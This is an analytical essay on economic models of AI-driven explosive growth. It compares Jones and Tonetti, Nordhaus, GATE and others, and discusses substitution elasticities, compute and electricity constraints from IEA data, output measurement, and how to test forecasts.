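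### Two futures

To model the long run, Jones and Tonetti include research. They assume that society spends a fixed share of output on finding new ideas. Ideas get harder to find, but they improve machines much more than they improve people. Machines then take over more tasks in both research and production, and the extra output pays for more ideas.

They run this loop at two speeds. In the first, machines across the economy keep their historical lead over people. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

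| | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above its old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The simulations behind the May slides run slightly faster, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the second case.

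The strength of the loop is roughly the exponent r from the equation dY/dt = kY^r. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

r ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − elasticity)) / growth of total output

For the historical case, r is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or just under 1; the fuller calculation gives 0.95. For the computer case, with an automation rate of 4%, r is about 2. So long as people keep a dwindling set of tasks, therefore, only the computer case has a mathematical singularity. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes in the historical case too, but probably not until the next century.

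Whether the first economy reaches a mathematical singularity depends on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5, a difference too small for economists to measure. At 0.5, the approximation puts r at about 1.3, and the January slides, which used that elasticity, had r at 1.4 and a singularity about 178 years away. Without a singularity, growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold, but the same formula would give 9% if r were 0.90 instead of 0.95.

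The 2060 date also depends on growth in the computer case jumping to 4.2% as soon as the simulation starts in 2020, which did not happen. The simulation is better read as showing that income would become infinite about forty years after machines everywhere began to improve like computers. A simple hyperbolic curve with the same starting growth and r would reach infinity in only 23 years, so the weak links delay that point by roughly 17 years.

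### Nordhaus's signs, updated

The study extends some of the statistics Nordhaus used as warning signs. The capital share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is close to the pace Nordhaus found for the whole economy up to the mid-2010s. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach his 80% mark around 2120.

Nordhaus counted the slow rise in information capital's share of the capital stock as weak evidence for a coming singularity, using a measure that included all software and research. Information technology's share of income suggests the opposite. If the owners of information capital now earn a smaller part of national income, the rise Nordhaus found is weaker evidence than it seemed.

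Productivity growth shows no clear effect from computing either, and forecasts of AI's effect on it over the next decade differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate, made in reply, of 0.7 points. TFP growth has averaged 1.2% a year since 1950, so the statistics would clearly show an increase of 0.7 points but not one of less than 0.1.

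A more basic difficulty is that growth can accelerate in Jones and Tonetti's model without a rising capital share. In the version where people keep a shrinking set of tasks, capital's share settles at about 36% while growth keeps accelerating. Workers concentrate in fewer and fewer tasks, which become extremely productive, and wages rise along with output. Someone who treats an 80% capital share as the sign of acceleration could therefore miss it entirely.

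The automation rate would be a better sign. With a stable capital share, growth of income per person in this model eventually equals the rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by (1 − elasticity). Growth of 20% a year would require machines to take over almost 14% of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve the number of those tasks about every five years. The estimated rate since 1950 is 1.7% a year, but that estimate comes from a chatbot, and no statistical agency publishes the rate.

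Investment in data centres could mislead in the opposite direction, because construction raises measured output before the computers do any useful work. If worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, at almost 1% of world output, grew by 70% in the past year, the increase alone was about 0.4% of world output, a noticeable part of total growth of around 3%. The true contribution is smaller if some of the builders and money would otherwise have gone to other projects. In American statistics, imported chips add nothing to measured output, because they are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports. This kind of growth stops when spending levels off, unless the data centres make the rest of the economy more productive.

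### Coey and McCluskey on what the past can show

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model has nothing particularly "AI" about it and would have looked familiar to an economist ten years earlier. He considers it a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth. He makes five suggestions:

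- New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest.
- AI research is not separate from other research, so the model cannot describe AI systems improving AI.
- The numbers come from decades of past data, but AI may change the relationships behind them, for example by helping scientists search and combine earlier work.
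- AI systems that work like employees could form a workforce of their own and grow much faster than the human one.
- People often work with AI on a task, so better machines could make human work on the bottlenecks more productive.

The second and fifth suggestions seem the strongest. A model with one stock of ideas cannot produce an explosion in software alone, which is where the fastest feedback might be. The model also assumes that computers only take tasks over from people and never make people better at them, which excludes cases like a doctor reading a scan with an AI system's help.

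The first is less convincing. Companies have always had good reason to try to remove bottlenecks, because scarce work is expensive, and the historical automation rate already includes their efforts. The fourth changes less than it appears to, since a machine in the model can already do everything a worker does in an automated task. The difference would be in how quickly a separate digital workforce could grow. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

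Coey was responding to the January version, in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040. The March version's computer case partly addresses the third objection by letting the future differ sharply from the past, but its speed is still based on the history of one industry.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, objects more to the assumptions about timing than to the model. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He also notes that the study's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that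 can learn many tasks.

McCluskey thinks that putting his own assumptions into Jones's model would produce his own forecast. At an elasticity of 0.3, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving the number left in a little more than three years. General-purpose robots as capable as people could take over tasks that quickly. McCluskey expects such robots around the end of the decade, but he interprets the slower simulation as implying that they will arrive in the 2040s or later.

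McCluskey's evidence is strongest for work on a computer, where METR's measurements show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. He extends this to physical work, arguing that robots now need mostly more data, more computation and ordinary engineering. He may be right, but progress at writing software is weak evidence of how quickly factories can build reliable robot hands. He also says that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. Yet he expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and the elasticity also matters when energy is the scarce input.

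*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI therefore might not settle their disagreement. McCluskey's dispute with Jones is unusual because it is mostly about timing.

### Whether more computing can replace researchers

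How far AI can speed up its own development also depends on weak links. Speakers on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, agreed that OpenAI could not have produced unlimited progress by running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 could not do AI research alone, and even with many people helping, more copies would eventually have stopped making a difference. AI systems and researchers were therefore complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

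The example is sound but dated. It shows that a weak system can't do work beyond its abilities, no matter how much of it is used. It doesn't give the elasticity for systems that can write and test code by themselves.

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the gain from automating research depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up 90% of the present cost of AI research, while the other tasks stay the same. Research output then rises 2.7-fold if the elasticity is 0.3 and tenfold if it is 0.5. With 99% automated, the gains are about sevenfold and a hundredfold, respectively. If the remaining work is mostly waiting for experiments on scarce chips, more efficient experiments would shorten the wait, but extra AI researchers would not.

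## What a good model of singularity-type growth would have to include

The number of AIs doing research depends on the number of chips, which depends on what the economy can pay for and build. Each existing model describes only some of these links. A good model would need seven components, and leaving out any one of them leads to a particular error.

### A stock of computing that output pays for

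The model needs a variable for the amount of computing in use, which rises when part of output is spent on new machines and falls as old ones wear out. Roodman's equation has no such variable, so its forecast is the same whether AI arrives early or late.

Projecting a computing trend without modeling the economy fails just as badly. If the world spends 1% of its output on computing and triples that amount every year while output stays the same, spending reaches 81% of output after four years. The trend cannot continue for a fifth year, because it would require 243% of output.

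Economic growth barely postpones this. Even if output grew by 20% a year, spending would reach 39% of output after four years and 98% after five. For spending to stay at 1% of output, output would have to triple every year. The trend must therefore slow unless output growth accelerates enormously, so anyone who extends it for a decade is also forecasting output.

Cheaper chips help somewhat more. If price-performance improves by 32% to 49% a year, purchases of computing can triple each year while spending slightly more than doubles. Spending that starts at 1% of world output, in an economy growing by 3% a year, would then equal all of world output after six or seven years, instead of a little over four without the improvement.

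### Progress that responds to effort and gets harder

In Nordhaus's model, computing improves at a fixed rate even if AI systems design better chips, so the model can miss an explosion that this feedback might cause. Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Each researcher stays equally productive however much has already been discovered, so the model produces an explosion too easily.

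*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of the intelligence explosion, collects evidence that research gets harder over time. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept Moore's law going only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration in AI needs very strong evidence.

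The semiconductor figure is less discouraging than it sounds. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. In the research equation, with progress proportional to effort, that gives

β = log(18)/log(3,000,000) ≈ 0.19

The 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research works out to only about 13% for each doubling of capacity. If chips had been doing the research, each doubling would also have doubled the workforce, which far outweighs a 13% loss. The fall is therefore compatible with an explosion. It doesn't show that one would have happened, since chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and progress may get harder more quickly near physical limits. The model needs an estimate of how fast the difficulty grows relative to the gains.

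### A rule for which tasks computing can do

A good model needs a rule for what computers can do. Without one, the modeler has to assume either that computers can do everything or that they will never do more than they do now. The first assumption gives dates that are too early, like Moravec's for human-level AI, and the second rules out explosive growth.

*GATE* lists several weaknesses of its rule linking automation to the size of the largest training run. The rule ranks all tasks on a single scale of complexity, so it can't distinguish office work from manual work, where AI has advanced more slowly. In the model, people never find new kinds of work and training data never run out. The rule also treats all computation as equivalent, although delays in moving data between chips may severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations.

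A better rule would have at least two scales, one for work on a computer and one for physical work. This would add another uncertain number, but the rule would no longer assume that rapid progress in software means rapid progress in physical work such as plumbing.

### Substitution in both production and research

The model needs to specify how well computing can replace other inputs in both research and production. If it does so only for research, it can't show how much an explosion in software would raise output. If it does so only for production, the number of AI researchers in the model may grow without the chips they need for experiments.

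Low substitutability doesn't rule out a period of explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that the temporary gains would be massive even if regulation or a taste for human-made goods kept large areas of the economy free of automation.

With an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold gain in output even if people keep tasks that earn 10% of income. That is growth of 26% a year if it is spread over ten years, but only 8% a year over thirty.

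### Time lags in building chips, power supplies and factories

In a model without lags, money becomes chips and power stations immediately, so growth accelerates too early. Ord's generation time covers the delay in developing a new AI system, but construction causes delays too.

GATE represents these by making rapid expansion expensive. Let x be the amount of computing added in a year, divided by the existing stock. With one scaling constant set to 1, the average cost of a new unit is its normal price multiplied by

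((1 + x)^χ − 1)/(χx)

The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise, and *GATE* considers values above 2. If χ is 3, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.1 times the normal price per unit, doubling it costs 2.3 times, and tripling it costs 4.3 times.

This slows expansion, but it is only a rough substitute for a real delay. GATE's planner can still get the computers this year by spending enough, whereas a company that needs a new factory has to wait for it to be built.

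The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the actual waiting times. The table uses figures from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

| What data centres need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| New chip or memory factory | about 2 years |
| Electrical transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI chips need large amounts of especially fast memory, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

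A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so 25 GW costs between $1 trillion and $1.25 trillion, or about 1% of world output. At those prices, 3% of world output would pay for about 75 GW, three times what the memory supply allows, so the spending example would hit a limit in its first year. Much of the extra money would only raise prices.

Once new memory factories open, electricity is likely to become the main constraint. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects that it will roughly double by 2030. It projects that use by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period, growing about 25% a year. Leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. At these rates, AI computing could grow by roughly 60% to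 75% a year, far less than the tripling of the chip stock in 2025.

If the stock kept tripling every year anyway and efficiency improved by 35% a year, electricity use by AI data centres would grow 2.2-fold a year. From about 150 TWh in 2025, it would pass the world's present electricity consumption, roughly 31,000 TWh, in 2032. Electricity supply would therefore limit the trend at about the same time as funding.

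Lists of planned projects are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, requests by large users to connect to the grid grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. About three-quarters of the earlier requests came from data centres. If that share still holds, filling all the requested data centres with AI servers would take nearly seven years of world production at the highest rate that memory supply allows. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share to go ahead.

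Delays in connecting to the grid depend partly on rules, which governments can change. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of stalled projects worldwide, including power plants and storage as well as data centres. It estimates that better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW in the near term. Some companies are avoiding the grid by generating their own electricity from gas, but the IEA expects this to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

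The IEA thinks these physical constraints will start to ease after 2030, so a good model would include them for the next few years and gradually relax them in the 2030s.

### Physical limits

Without physical limits, a model can produce infinite computing or output. GATE applies the same kind of limit to hardware and software. When hardware is halfway to its maximum efficiency on a logarithmic scale, the same research effort produces half the growth it otherwise would.

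*GATE* sets its heat limit on total computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming that computers use 1% of the solar energy available to the Earth and that conventional chips reach their theoretical maximum efficiency. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 operations a year, so the limit is about 300 million times higher. If that stock tripled every year, it would reach the limit around the end of 2043, a few years before Roodman's date.

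The heat limit therefore rules out a mathematical singularity in computing, but it hardly affects when an economic singularity would start. Limits on memory and electricity would slow computing progress long before the heat limit did.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Most forecasts vary the numbers in an equation but not its form. The next table compares two formulas for the growth rate of a quantity, A, such as the efficiency of AI software. In both, A starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year.

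| Years from start | Growth rate 0.1 × A^0.2 | Growth rate 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × ln A) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 3,125 | 460 |
| 50 | infinite | 5,400 |

After ten years the results differ by less than 1%, too small a gap for any realistic measurement of software efficiency to detect, but only the first has a singularity, in year 50. Ord finds a logarithmic formula plausible if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

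Leaving out this uncertainty leads to false precision. Roodman's equation gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever comes. A forecaster who gave a model of permanently steady growth even a 10% chance of being right would have to put that probability at 10% or more.

GATE has an optional module in which investors consider several possible links between computing and automation, then update their views as they see how AI develops. This is useful, but the rest of the equations stay fixed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* in effect uses judgement to allow for what growth models leave out. It finds that these models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, but it puts the chance of such growth this century at only about even, given near-complete automation.

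### What counts as output when computing is nearly free

A model with all seven components could still give a misleading answer if it measured output badly. To add up computers and haircuts, statisticians have to value them at some set of prices, and the choice of prices greatly affects the total when one price collapses.

Suppose an economy produces 2 units of computing and 98 units of everything else, each priced at $1. Computing then becomes a thousand times cheaper and people use a thousand times more of it, while everything else stays the same. They still spend $2 on computing.

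| How statisticians value output | Measured change |
|---|---|
| At the old prices | 21-fold rise |
| At the new prices | 2% rise |
| At prices updated in many small steps | 15% rise |

Using the old prices overstates the gain, because it counts the two-thousandth unit of computing as worth as much as the first. Using the new prices understates the gain, because even the first units then count for almost nothing. Chaining, which updates the prices in small steps, measures the gain correctly in this example if demand for computing has an elasticity of 1 throughout. American statisticians switched to chaining in 1996, partly because computer prices had been distorting the old figures.

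A forecaster can make an economic singularity appear by choosing the wrong index. If computing triples every year in this economy while everything else stays the same, growth measured at the original prices passes 20% in the third year. In a chained index, computing adds only 2.2 percentage points a year if it stays at 2% of spending.

Chained output can still be too low. If pupils switch from paid tutors to a free AI system and learn as much as before, the tutors' fees disappear from output.

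Statisticians also have to decide what one unit of AI is. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, but AI tripled that year if measured by the chip stock. The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so the number of tasks could have grown fifteenfold if people had kept asking for the same mix. Instead, they moved towards video, long chains of reasoning and other uses that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

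A good model should therefore state which index it uses and predict some physical quantities. Energy use alone would be a poor check, because an AI boom might be mainly in services. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035. That is some evidence against Vinding's view that energy has to grow in step with the economy, though the estimate doesn't cover anything like a growth explosion.

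### How the existing models compare

In the table, "AI-research models" means Solomonoff's equations, the research equation with AI researchers, Tadepalli's model and Ord's.

| Requirement | Roodman | Hanson's modes | Nordhaus | GATE | Jones and Tonetti | AI-research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing stock paid for by output | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only within capital as a whole | No |
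| Progress that responds to effort and gets harder | For the economy as a whole | No | No | Yes | For all machines together | Mostly for software |
| Rule for which tasks computing can do | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Tadepalli only |
| Substitution | No | Between modes | In production | In production | In both | In research, Tadepalli only |
| Time lags | No | No | No | As higher costs | No | Ord only |
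| Physical limits | In one variant | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Uncertainty about the model | Random shocks only | Two formulas | Three elasticity cases | Several automation rules | Two futures | Ranges of inputs |

No model meets every requirement, and the last row is weak throughout. Even so, each model is useful for something.

Roodman's curve is a good reason not to treat steady growth as the only sensible starting point, and Hanson's modes are a reason to watch small, fast-growing sectors. Nordhaus's model is better for working out what would have to happen in the economy before cheap computing could transform it.

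GATE works best for comparisons, such as comparing the effect of a two-year delay in chip supply with that of slower software progress. Jones and Tonetti's framework can estimate the value of automating part of the economy. The AI-research models show what we would need to measure to find out whether software could speed up its own development.

### The argument for simple models

GATE meets the most requirements, but its default forecast for 2027 is far too high. Each added link requires another estimate, and a poor estimate may do more harm than leaving the link out.

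Suppose a forecast multiplies five numbers, each typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result is still typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (2^√5). A crude formula that always gave an answer three times too high would be more accurate than this forecast nearly half the time.

Large models also make mistakes harder to spot. Epoch AI warns that some of GATE's results may come from failures in the program that searches for the best investment path, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change sharply. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub wrote that he came away without one clear idea he could briefly explain to a colleague. He recommended starting with a simpler model built around a single important result.

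The weakness of this argument is that omitting a number from a model doesn't remove the uncertainty about its value. Roodman's equation contains no elasticity of substitution, but its forecast still depends on the assumption that whatever governed substitution in the past will continue to govern it.

I think the best starting point is a small model with a computing stock, a limit on spending, a rule for automation and one elasticity. Researchers should add another variable only if it improves predictions of data not used to build the model.

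### Comparing the two kinds in advance

A fair comparison needs forecasts that modellers publish before anyone knows the results. They would fix their code and settings, then give probabilities for the same quantities on the same dates, such as chained growth in world output in 2030. The comparison should also include a forecast of steady 3% growth, to show whether either kind of model beats the conventional view. Any revision should count as a new forecast, since otherwise modellers could keep adjusting a model until it fitted the results.

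The forecasts already differ enough to test. Roodman's line implies that the world economy will grow by more than 10% a year in 2030, while in Jones and Tonetti's historical case income per person will grow by little more than 2%.

Judges could score each forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one model gives a 40% chance that growth in 2030 will exceed 6%, and another gives 5%. If growth does exceed 6%, the evidence favours the first model by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. It would take five independent results like the second to outweigh one like the first, and growth in successive years isn't independent, so a few years of growth at or below 6% can't show which model is better.

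Detailed models can be tested earlier because they also predict the chip stock, spending on computing, electricity use and software efficiency. *GATE* suggests that a version of its model with markets instead of a central planner could predict wages and interest rates too. These partly reflect people's expectations, so they might reveal an error in a model years before output does.

Afterwards, researchers could rerun each detailed model using the amount of computing that companies had actually installed. If its output forecast became accurate, the original error was in the assumed computing trend. If the forecast was still wrong, the model was wrong about how computing affects the economy. Researchers can't separate the errors of an output-only model this way, but its output forecasts could still be more accurate. If they stayed more accurate while AI took over a growing share of work, that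 would be strong evidence that forecasters can leave computing out.
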